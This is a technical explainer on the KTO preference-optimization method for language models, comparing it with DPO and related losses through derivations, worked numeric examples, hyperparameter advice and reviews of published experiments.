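Ethayarajh and colleagues define a wider class of human-aware losses, which includes both KTO and DPO. Leaving aside an optional rescaling of the implied reward, a loss belongs to the class if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a\;v\big(h_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[h_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C.$$

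Here $v$ is a non-decreasing value function, $Q$ is the distribution of responses used to set the reference point, and $a$ and $C$ do not depend on the policy or the reference model. The coefficient $a$ can vary between examples, so it can be negative for good responses and positive for bad ones.

To fit DPO into this form, treat the rejected response $y_l$ as part of the prompt and let $Q$ always return it. With $v(z) = \log\sigma(\beta z)$, $a = -1$ and $C = 0$, the formula becomes the DPO loss. The two methods then differ as follows:

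| | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Average implied reward of the policy's responses | Implied reward of the rejected response |
| Value function | $\sigma(\beta z)$ | $\log\sigma(\beta z)$ |
| Sensitivity to large losses | Falls toward zero | Rises toward a maximum |

PPO's loss is also a human-aware loss. Losses outside this class include conditional supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to write good and bad responses after different markers, and SLiC, which combines a pairwise margin loss with imitation. A human-aware loss must have the same value whenever the policy equals the reference model, since all implied rewards are then zero. These two losses don't meet that requirement because they also depend on the probability the model assigns to the text.

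Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether membership in the class matters by training models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. DPO and a simplified PPO that used only stored data did at least as well as the two methods outside the class at every size, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Since the four methods differ in many other ways, this is weak evidence that human-like value functions are the cause. The definition doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity.

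The simplified PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, even though its only rewards were +1 for each chosen response and −1 for each rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this as a sign that binary labels might be enough, and developed KTO to use them more reliably.

### The reference point

In KTO, the reference point for a prompt is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. By definition, this equals the average implied reward of the policy's own responses:

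$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[h_\theta(x,y')\big].$$

A response therefore counts as a gain only if its implied reward is higher than the average for what the policy now writes. If the policy makes a good response more likely through a crude change that affects everything it writes, the reference point rises too, and the value of the good response hardly improves. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this makes the model learn what is specifically good about the response.

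This baseline can also remove the partition function, which in DPO cancels only because there are two responses. For the best policy $\pi^*$ under the RLHF objective, the implied reward of each response includes the term $-\log Z(x)$, and so does their average. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$h^*(x,y) - z_0 = \frac{r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y')]}{\beta}.$$

This is the amount by which the response's reward exceeds the policy's average reward for the prompt, divided by $\beta$. KTO can still find a different policy. In the toy case with rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy's average reward is 1.59. Response B, which the annotator marked good, is below this average, so KTO would keep raising its probability.

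Computing the reference point exactly would require sampling many responses from the policy for each prompt, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the examples that it processes together, a group called a microbatch. It pairs each prompt with the response from the next example and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_\theta(x_i, y_{i+1})\right),$$

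where the last prompt takes the first response. If a microbatch has four mismatched pairs with implied rewards of 6, 3, 1 and −2, the reference point is 2 for all four examples. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero, since a KL divergence can't be negative. The matched responses would be a poor baseline because people have usually selected them as clearly good or bad, and their implied rewards tend to be extreme.

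This estimate is biased in several ways. The policy would not write a birthday message after a question about the sky, so that message's implied reward is a poor guide to the policy's usual responses. Replacing negative averages with zero pushes the estimate up. The estimate can also be too low if the policy learns to avoid certain bad text after any prompt. Because all prompts in a microbatch share one estimate, differences between their partition functions no longer cancel exactly.

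Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the estimate by pointing out that people's reference points are biased too, since people give too much weight to whatever they have judged recently. The analogy is loose, because annotators don't judge a response to one prompt as an answer to another. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a better argument for sharing one number across a batch. It adapts KTO to diffusion language models and includes a proof that a shared baseline of this kind is the best constant for a batch.

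KTO holds the reference point fixed when calculating each update, which makes training more stable. If gradients passed through it, the model could increase the value of a good response by making the mismatched texts less likely, or the value of a bad response by making them more likely. The reference point therefore affects only the size of each example's update.

A developer can sometimes do without the KL estimate. If supervised fine-tuning has already used the same good responses, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest fixing it at zero to save computation. They advise against this in other cases, and in one of their tests it lowered scores on two reasoning benchmarks by about 4 points each. In *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation, Hugging Face also describes a related loss, APO-zero, that uses no KL estimate, and recommends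 it when the good examples are better than what the model usually writes.

### Which examples KTO ignores

Let $z = h_\theta(x,y) - z_0$ be the distance of a response from the reference point. The gradient of the loss on a good response is

$$-\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\sigma(-\beta z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

For a bad response, the sign flips and $\lambda_U$ replaces $\lambda_D$. The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

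Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the reference point is 2 and both weights are 1. A good response with an implied reward of 5 is 3 above the reference point. Its value is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and its gradient weight is about 0.024, close to the maximum of 0.025. A good response with an implied reward of −60 has a weight of only about 0.0002, so it barely affects training, even though the policy has made it far less likely instead of more likely.

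DPO treats such cases very differently. The table compares a good response at various distances from KTO's reference point with a chosen response whose implied reward differs from that of the rejected one by the same amount:

| Distance or difference | Value in KTO | Weight in KTO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −62 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0998 |
| −22 | 0.100 | 0.0090 | 0.0900 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
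| 3 | 0.574 | 0.0244 | 0.0426 |
| 38 | 0.978 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 |

Each KTO weight equals the DPO weight in the same row multiplied by the response's value. The two weights are therefore almost equal for examples that the policy already gets right. For the examples that it gets most wrong, DPO's weight is close to its maximum of 0.1 and KTO's is close to zero. Rafailov and colleagues consider it important that DPO gives more weight to misordered pairs, and found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

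Ignoring the hardest examples helps when an annotator has mislabeled them, for instance by marking a bad response as good. But if a hard example is labeled correctly and shows something the model badly needs to learn, the model may never learn it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this risk. With $\beta = 0.01$, the response at −60 would have 91% of the maximum weight, compared with 0.8% when $\beta = 0.1$.

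The implied reward of a response is summed over all its tokens, so a response of 300 tokens reaches −60 if the policy makes each token about 18% less likely on average. KTO doesn't correct for length, so it can start to ignore a long response after much smaller changes per token than it would take for a short one. No example has this problem at the start of training, when all implied rewards are zero.

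### Unbalanced labels and other settings

Binary labels are often unbalanced, for example when users report bad answers more often than they praise good ones. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

With one good example for every ten bad ones, a developer could keep $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. The good examples together then have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones.

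The researchers found this range by experiment, and the best value varied with the data. A good-to-bad ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets, whichever label was rarer, while equal totals worked best on UltraFeedback. They suspect good examples deserve more weight because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones. They suggest giving bad examples the larger total when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic text.

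The rule doesn't apply if all labels are the same. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained only on good examples with a small $\beta$, the results were similar to those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained on bad examples alone, and advises small training steps in that case.

The two sources give slightly different advice on other settings. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, and the effective batch size is the number of examples that contribute to a step. Hardware often can't process all these examples at once, so it processes them in several microbatches.

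| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at 0.000005 | Default 0.000001 |
| Microbatch size | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Effective batch size | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Total weight of good to bad examples | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 in most cases | Default 0.1 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting. The best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, so a developer who switches from DPO to KTO without raising the rate may undertrain the model. Their starting rate is five times the maximum Hugging Face recommends for most models when $\beta$ is 0.1, so it makes sense to try rates between the two. If the implied rewards of good and bad examples both fall during training, the rate is probably too high.

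The minimum microbatch size follows from how KTO estimates the reference point. If a microbatch has only one example, there is no other response to pair with the prompt, and if it has two, the estimate depends on just two mismatched texts. A large effective batch doesn't solve this, because KTO makes a separate estimate for each microbatch.

The best $\beta$ depends on the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest values from 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and from 0.1 to 0.5 if it is very capable.

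### Is KTO loss-averse?

KTO has its origin in prospect theory, so many descriptions present it as loss-averse. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes KTO's loss function as accounting for people's loss aversion. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up. Hugging Face describes KTO as weighting good and bad examples differently to reflect loss aversion.

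KTO's default weights for good and bad responses are both 1, as the guide and Hugging Face's documentation state, so a good and a bad response at the same distance from the reference point have equally strong effects on the model's update. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this setting loss-neutral. For unbalanced data, their rule gives good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion.

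A developer can make KTO loss-averse by setting $\lambda_U$ higher than $\lambda_D$, but this may not help. In one experiment on balanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept $\lambda_U$ at 1 and halved $\lambda_D$, which roughly matches the loss aversion Brown and colleagues found in people. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling $\lambda_D$ instead also lowered the score, to 45.3.

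DPO comes closer to loss aversion than default KTO does, because DPO's value function, $\log\sigma(\beta z)$, is steeper for losses than for gains. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 2.7 times as steep 10 units below the reference point as it is 10 units above.

### Splitting pairs into good and bad labels

Most public feedback datasets consist of preference pairs, so researchers often split the pairs to train with KTO. They mark the chosen response good and the rejected one bad, which Hugging Face's software does automatically. A dataset of $n$ pairs becomes $2n$ examples, half marked good. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this labeling naive and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

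The assumption fails when both responses are good or both are bad. For the question about the blue sky, the pair "A over B" becomes "A good, B bad", although B scored 6 out of 7. The pair "C over D" becomes "C good, D bad", although C is false. If the pairs came from ratings, the developer has converted the data twice, and the original ratings would have given more accurate labels.

Splitting also discards the record of which responses the annotator compared. The pairs "A over B" and "C over D" produce the same four labels as "A over D" and "C over B". The second set includes a preference for a false answer over a correct one, but the labels don't show this.

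At the start of training, splitting pairs doesn't change the direction of learning. All implied rewards and the reference point are zero, so default KTO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down equally hard, as DPO does. If a developer splits all six pairs from the sky question, B gets two good labels and one bad one, so its probability rises overall. If the only pair with B is "A over B", KTO pushes B down.

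The two methods diverge as training continues. Suppose other examples have taught the policy to explain the sky well, so that A's implied reward is 60 and B's is 20, while the reference point is still 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO's weight on the pair "A over B" is only 0.0018, because A is already far ahead. KTO's weight on B is 0.012, nearly seven times as large, because B is labelled bad and is still well above the reference point. KTO pushes B below the average of the policy's outputs, whereas under DPO B only has to be less favoured than A.

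Pairs of good responses may be the most useful for DPO. *AIR* (2025) compares DPO training on pairs with similar score gaps but different levels of quality. When the chosen response scored at least 8, models did 9.35 points better overall than when it scored 6 or less. A pair scored 9 and 7 is therefore better training material than one scored 3 and 1, but splitting it into single labels for KTO would mark the response that scored 7 as bad. The experiment used DPO, so it doesn't show how much such labels would harm KTO.

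A wrong label is less likely when the good and bad responses differ widely in quality. When Liu and colleagues trained KTO on newly written responses, they sampled eight per prompt, paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest, and then split each pair into one good and one bad example. They report that this worked better than labelling responses by fixed score thresholds. One possible reason is that the best and worst of eight responses are good and bad relative to what the model can do on that prompt, while a fixed threshold could mark all eight responses to an easy prompt as good.

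## Does KTO match pairwise training, and why?

In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who designed KTO, the method did at least as well as DPO even when both learned from the same preference pairs. This result is unexpected because splitting pairs into single labels loses information. They had designed KTO for cases where binary labels are plentiful enough to make up for their weaker signal.

### The original tests

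The researchers trained four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, all from 2023. The training data combined three public preference datasets: Anthropic's HH, OpenAssistant and Stanford SHP. DPO received the pairs, and KTO received the same responses split into good and bad examples. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with preferred answers from the datasets.

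After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Part of KTO's lead arose because Llama models trained with DPO alone wrote much longer answers and tended to invent further turns of the conversation. KTO kept answers at about their original length, and at 13 and 30 billion parameters it did as well without fine-tuning as with it.

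The largest gap appeared when the researchers took the fine-tuned model behind Zephyr and trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback. They also tested several changes to KTO. The table gives scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and chat (AlpacaEval 2), and the average over these and three other benchmarks:

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
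|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| KTO with a log loss, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| KTO with a straight line as value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

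KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is probably real, but smaller differences in that column may be noise. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions and a standard error of 3 to 4 points per score. KTO did worse than DPO on one of the benchmarks not shown, TydiQA, which tests multilingual question answering (31.2 against 36.5).

The log-loss version of KTO in the table still learns from single labels and uses KTO's reference point, but its value function is DPO's $\log\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. Its scores are close to DPO's on all three benchmarks. Most of KTO's lead in this experiment therefore seems to come from the shape of the loss, and little of it from replacing pairs with single labels.

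Two further tests address the objection that KTO's examples still came in pairs. In one, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's. The win rate was 0.600 with DPO, 0.652 with KTO on all responses, and 0.631 with KTO on one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The 90% confidence interval on each figure is nearly ±0.04, so the results show that KTO did about as well as DPO on far less data, but not that it did better. In the other test, they discarded 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B, kept all the bad ones, and raised the weight of each remaining good example to 13.33. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full dataset.

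KTO evidently doesn't need both responses from a pair. But in these tests a "good" label still meant that the response had won a comparison, so the tests don't show how KTO performs when people label single responses.

People judged the results in only one experiment. Annotators compared answers from the two OpenAssistant models with the dataset's answers on 214 prompts each. The prompts excluded questions that required expertise. Annotators preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference.

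### Comparisons by other researchers

Other researchers have found that DPO beats KTO. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset. KTO raised the win rate by only about half as much as DPO. Koh's student project at Stanford, *Comparative Analysis of Preference-Informed Alignment Techniques for Language Model Alignment*, reports that DPO beat KTO and several other methods on dialogue, summaries and AlpacaEval 2, again with Mistral-7B. Koh used 128 samples for each win rate, which gives a standard error of more than 4 percentage points.

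A more recent paper, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), found no clear winner between KTO and DPO across seven benchmarks and three code-writing models with 1.5 to 6.7 billion parameters. KTO scored higher in seven of the 21 comparisons, DPO scored higher in six, and they tied in eight. Most of the differences were tiny. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, KTO led with two of the models, each time by a single problem out of 148. Target-DPO, a variant that concentrates the loss on the code that a bug fix changed, beat KTO on HumanEval+ with two of the three models but lost to it on LiveCodeBench with all three.

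The learning rates complicate all of these results, because KTO usually needs a higher rate than DPO:

| Test | Rate for DPO | Rate for KTO | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | KTO better or no clear difference |
| Jung and colleagues, HH data | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | DPO better |
| Koh | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | DPO better |
| *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | Even |

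Using the same learning rate for both methods probably undertrains KTO. This makes KTO's success in the original tests more impressive, and it could explain some or all of its losses in the next two tests. Only the code study gave KTO a higher rate, at the low end of the recommended range.

The code study also differs from the others in its labels. Programs were labeled good if they passed their tests and bad if they failed, so the labels didn't depend on annotators' taste or consistency. An even result on such labels is little evidence for or against KTO's supposed advantage with noisy human feedback.

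Test results do allow finer labels than people usually give. The same researchers split programs into functions, tested each function separately, and added a KTO loss for each one, so a program that fails because of one faulty function no longer counts against the correct ones. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised success on the hard part of BigCodeBench from 11.5% to 12.8% and on LiveCodeBench from 11.6% to 12.7%. Results got worse when the researchers took the labels from GPT-5.4 mini instead of tests. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, so nearly half of the correct functions were labeled bad.

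### Diffusion models and newly written responses

Researchers have also applied KTO to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel over several steps. Generating text this way makes the exact probability of a response, which both DPO and KTO need, impractical to compute. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* introduces ELBO-KTO, which replaces the log-probability with a lower bound. To estimate the bound, the method masks random parts of the response several times and measures how well the model restores them.

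When LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, was trained with ELBO-KTO, an AI judge preferred its answers to the original model's 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. LLaDA-1.5, a version of the same model that its developers trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, reached 57.2% and 60.3%. The comparison favours ELBO-KTO because its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, while LLaDA-1.5 learned from different data. The result shows that KTO works on diffusion models, but it doesn't show that single labels suit them better than pairs.

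ELBO-KTO also tests the reference point. It uses the average implied reward of the actual examples in the batch, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had advised against, whereas KTO pairs prompts with mismatched responses. The batch average raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points over no reference point in all three settings tested. The experiment didn't include KTO's own estimate, so it supports using a reference point but doesn't show which one is best.

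All the tests so far used stored responses. The Humanline experiments by Liu and colleagues compared this with online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. For all three, win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with online training as with training on the same number of examples from other models' stored responses. A developer who only compares DPO with KTO on stored data could therefore miss a larger improvement from training either one online.

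Liu and colleagues then closed this gap without generating new responses. The Humanline changes update the reference model and keep each token's probability ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. With these changes, all three methods did about as well on stored data as online, and GRPO trained more than six times faster than its online version. The stored responses had to be reasonably likely under the starting model; training on the least likely quarter gave significantly worse results. A reward model supplied the labels and GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so this experiment didn't involve people either.

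### Do KTO's theorems explain its results?

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theorems to explain how KTO can do better than DPO on the same data. One states that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt can change the value of the responses, as KTO's value function defines it, even though the predicted choices and the best policy stay the same. If so, fitting people's choices, as DPO does, isn't enough to determine how much value they get from the responses.

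If the four sky responses have rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, with $\beta = 1$ and the reference point fixed at zero, response A has a value of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and D has a value of 0.12. Adding 10 to every reward raises both values above 0.999 but doesn't change the preferences.

In its revised form, the theorem explicitly holds the reference point fixed while the rewards shift. KTO's reference point is instead an average over the policy's own responses. If the baseline is the average reward, a shift of $c(x)$ cancels:

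$$r(x,y) + c(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y') + c(x)\big] = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

In the example, the best policy's average reward rises from 1.59 to 11.59. Response A is 0.41 above the average both times, so its value stays at 0.60. A baseline shared by several prompts would cancel only part of a shift in one prompt's rewards. But KTO uses implied rewards, which can't all rise by the same amount for a prompt because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. The theorem therefore shows that preferences don't determine value when people judge by a fixed outside standard, but it doesn't show that KTO has an advantage as used in practice.

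The researchers suggest that the theorem may help explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges (10.8 points) than with GPT-4 as the judge (5.2 points). The difference between the two leads is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

The other theorem concerns contradictory labels. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers response $y_a$ and the rest prefer $y_b$. The DPO loss is lowest when

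$$\frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}.$$

If the reference model favours $y_b$ strongly enough, the final policy still favours it, even though the majority prefers $y_a$. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update, by contrast, always raises the odds of $y_a$ if good and bad labels have equal weights. They conclude that KTO has better worst-case outcomes.

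The worst case is fairly extreme at the usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$. With 60% agreement, DPO multiplies the odds of the majority's response by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The trained model therefore favours the minority's response only if the reference model favoured it by more than 58 to 1. The threshold is 1.5 to 1 with 51% agreement and about 4,800 to 1 with 70%. Whole responses can differ in probability by such factors, since 58 to 1 is a gap of only 4 in log-probability. Even then, DPO has moved the odds a long way toward the majority's response, and the remaining preference for the minority's response is an intended effect of keeping the policy close to the reference model.

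The theorem also compares the endpoint of DPO's training with the direction of KTO's updates. Starting from the reference model, DPO's updates at first point the same way as KTO's, raising the odds of $y_a$ until those odds have grown by a factor of 58. A fair comparison requires knowing where KTO's updates lead.

### KTO as a majority vote

Consider one response that many people have labelled, with a share $p$ of the labels good. Hold the reference point fixed, set both weights to 1, and write $s = \sigma(\beta[h_\theta(x,y) - z_0])$ for the logistic value of the response. Each good label has a loss of $1-s$ and each bad label has a loss of $s$, so the average loss is

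$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s = p + (1-2p)\,s.$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so its lowest point is at one end. If more than half of the labels are good, training pushes $s$ toward 1, whether the share is 51% or 99%. If fewer than half are good, it pushes $s$ toward 0. In the contradictory pairs, a share $p$ of the labels for $y_a$ are good and a share $1-p$ of those for $y_b$ are, so KTO pushes one response up and the other down as far as it can.

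A log loss behaves differently. With the same labels, the average is

$$-p\log s - (1-p)\log(1-s),$$

which is lowest at $s = p$. The table shows the targets of both losses, with the last column giving the best distance from the reference point under the log loss when $\beta = 0.1$:

| Share of good labels | Slope of KTO's loss | KTO's target for $s$ | Log loss's target for $s$ | Target distance under log loss |
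|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | −4.1 |
| 51% | −0.02 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 60% | −0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 99% | −0.98 | 1 | 0.99 | 46 |

KTO partly accounts for the share of agreement, since the slope is 49 times as steep at 99% approval as at 51%. The response with 99% approval therefore rises faster and takes priority when the two conflict. But how far the response with 51% approval rises depends on when training stops, not on how many people liked it. In practice, few responses reach the extreme, because the reference point also moves and responses share the same network.

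Most datasets have only one label per response, so $p$ usually describes a type of response. Suppose people mark 51% of answers that open with a joke as good, and other features of the answers don't matter. KTO then pushes the model toward opening with a joke whenever possible, even though people mark almost half of such answers as bad.

This voting behaviour helps when labels contain random mistakes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, the slope is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so it keeps its sign as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With 20% of labels flipped, a response with 99% approval falls to about 79%. KTO's target stays at 1, while the log loss's target distance drops from 46 to about 13. The derivation supports the researchers' claim that KTO handles noise well, and their advice to prefer DPO when preferences are consistent and clean. Their experiments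 don't vary the amount of noise to test this.

The same behaviour is a drawback when people disagree, because KTO cannot distinguish a label that expresses a minority's taste from a mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO settles contradictions in the majority's favour, which conflicts with many theories of fairness, including John Rawls's. They add that wide use of models trained this way could make people's preferences more alike.

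KTO makes a response more likely if its share of good labels exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$, which is one half only when the weights are equal. With the weights of 13.33 and 1 from the test on unbalanced data, 7% is enough. Such a low threshold was reasonable in that test because the researchers had removed good labels at random. It would be less reasonable if good labels were rare because most answers were bad.

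### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues use the log loss in Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO). They treat the policy as a classifier that predicts whether a response is good, with $\beta$ times the implied reward as its score. Leaving out two refinements, the loss for a good response $y_w$ and a bad response $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

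They prove that this is always larger than the DPO loss on the same two responses. The proof takes one line. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}.$$

If we take logarithms and set $a = \beta h_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $b = -\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)$, the left side becomes the classifier's loss and the right side becomes DPO's. Pushing the classifier's loss close to zero therefore pushes DPO's close to zero, even though no term in the classifier's loss contains both responses. KTO's loss can't provide this guarantee, because it never exceeds 2 for the two responses together, while DPO's loss has no upper limit.

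The guarantee is loose when both implied rewards are high or both are low. If the scores are 3 for the good response and 1 for the bad one, DPO's loss is 0.13 but the classifier's is 1.36, mostly because the bad response has a positive score. BCO's first refinement subtracts a baseline $\delta$ from every score, halfway between the average scores of good and bad examples. In this case $\delta = 2$, the scores become 1 and −1, and the loss falls to 0.63. This baseline has the same role as KTO's reference point, but Jung and colleagues derive it by minimizing the gap to DPO's loss.

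The second refinement deals with prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most good labels will be on writing prompts and most bad ones on coding prompts, and the classifier can partly learn to tell the topics apart. BCO trains a small separate model to predict from the prompt alone whether its label is good, and multiplies the loss on each bad example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}.$$

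Bad answers to coding prompts then count for less, and bad answers to writing prompts count for more. The weight shifts the target scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, so the differences in approval between those responses stay the same.

On paired data, the log loss alone did worse than DPO. Adding the baseline clearly improved it, and it then beat DPO with StableLM on Anthropic's HH data and with Mistral on UltraFeedback. For a more realistic test, the researchers took one model's responses from UltraFeedback and marked those with the top helpfulness score as good and the rest as bad. GPT-4 gave the scores, so these labels only imitate users' reactions. StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2% with the log loss alone, 13.8% with the baseline, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both. KTO did not improve StableLM on two of the three datasets of this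 kind.

These results are hard to reconcile with the original KTO tests, in which a log loss lowered scores on every benchmark in the table. The two studies used different baselines, and Jung and colleagues trained KTO at a learning rate that was probably too low. The comparison doesn't establish which loss is better, but it shows that a log loss can work well with a suitable baseline. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, warn that BCO's baseline can drift toward whichever label is more common in a batch. They track the averages for good and bad examples separately to prevent this.

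### Is prospect theory needed to explain KTO?

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute part of the success of KTO and DPO to biases these methods share with people. The experiments better support a simpler account, in which KTO is a classifier with a baseline and a bounded loss. With equal weights and labels of 1 and 0, KTO's loss is the absolute difference between the label and the prediction $s$. Minimizing that difference produces the majority vote, without any assumption about how people perceive gains and losses.

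Tests of KTO's individual parts support the same conclusion. Loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, is absent from KTO's default settings and lowered scores when the researchers added it. Diminishing sensitivity seems to matter, since replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 6.1. But a straight line also removes every limit on the loss, so training keeps lowering the probability of bad responses that the policy has already almost stopped producing, which can ruin a model regardless of human psychology. The baseline helps too, but BCO derives one from DPO's loss, and ELBO-KTO's analysis justifies one as a way to reduce random variation in training.

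Liu and colleagues extend the psychological account to reinforcement learning. People tend to overestimate rare events, so a 20% chance of winning $100 might feel like 30%. The researchers prove that the limit PPO and GRPO place on probability ratios is a special case of sampling with such a bias. The proof assumes that people misjudge the probability of text in the same way as the probability of winning money, which nobody has measured. The researchers' variant of GRPO also helped in mathematics, where the reward depended on correct answers and formatting. With new responses sampled only once every 64 steps, it matched ordinary online training at 59.3% on a test of competition problems. The researchers suggest that human biases may still matter in mathematics because reasoning is expressed in language. A more direct explanation is that limiting the ratios and updating the reference model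 keep training stable when the responses are out of date.

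## How can numeric scores train a model without pairs?

The simplest way to use scores without pairs is to turn them into binary labels and train with KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labeling responses that score above a threshold as good and the rest as bad, and giving extreme scores more weight. They didn't test this, and they left losses designed for scores to future work.

### Turning scores into good and bad labels

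With a threshold of 4, the ratings of 7, 6, 2 and 1 for the sky responses become good, good, bad and bad. These labels keep the rough level of each response but no longer distinguish A from B or C from D. Weighting each label by the distance of its score from the threshold restores some of the difference. The weights are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so A has 1.5 times the influence of B.

The weights also change what KTO does when raters disagree. Let $a$ be a score, $t$ the threshold and $s$ the logistic value that KTO gives the response, between 0 and 1. The weighted loss is $(a-t)(1-s)$ for a good response and $(t-a)s$ for a bad one. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $-(a-t)$ in both cases, so KTO makes a response more likely if its average score is above the threshold and less likely if it is below. Suppose three people give similar responses scores of 5, 5 and 1. Unweighted KTO makes such responses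 more likely because two of the three labels are good, but weighted KTO makes them less likely because their average score of 3.7 is below the threshold.

Even with these weights, KTO has no finite target, so it pushes a response with an average score of 4.1 in the same direction as one with an average of 7, but more slowly.

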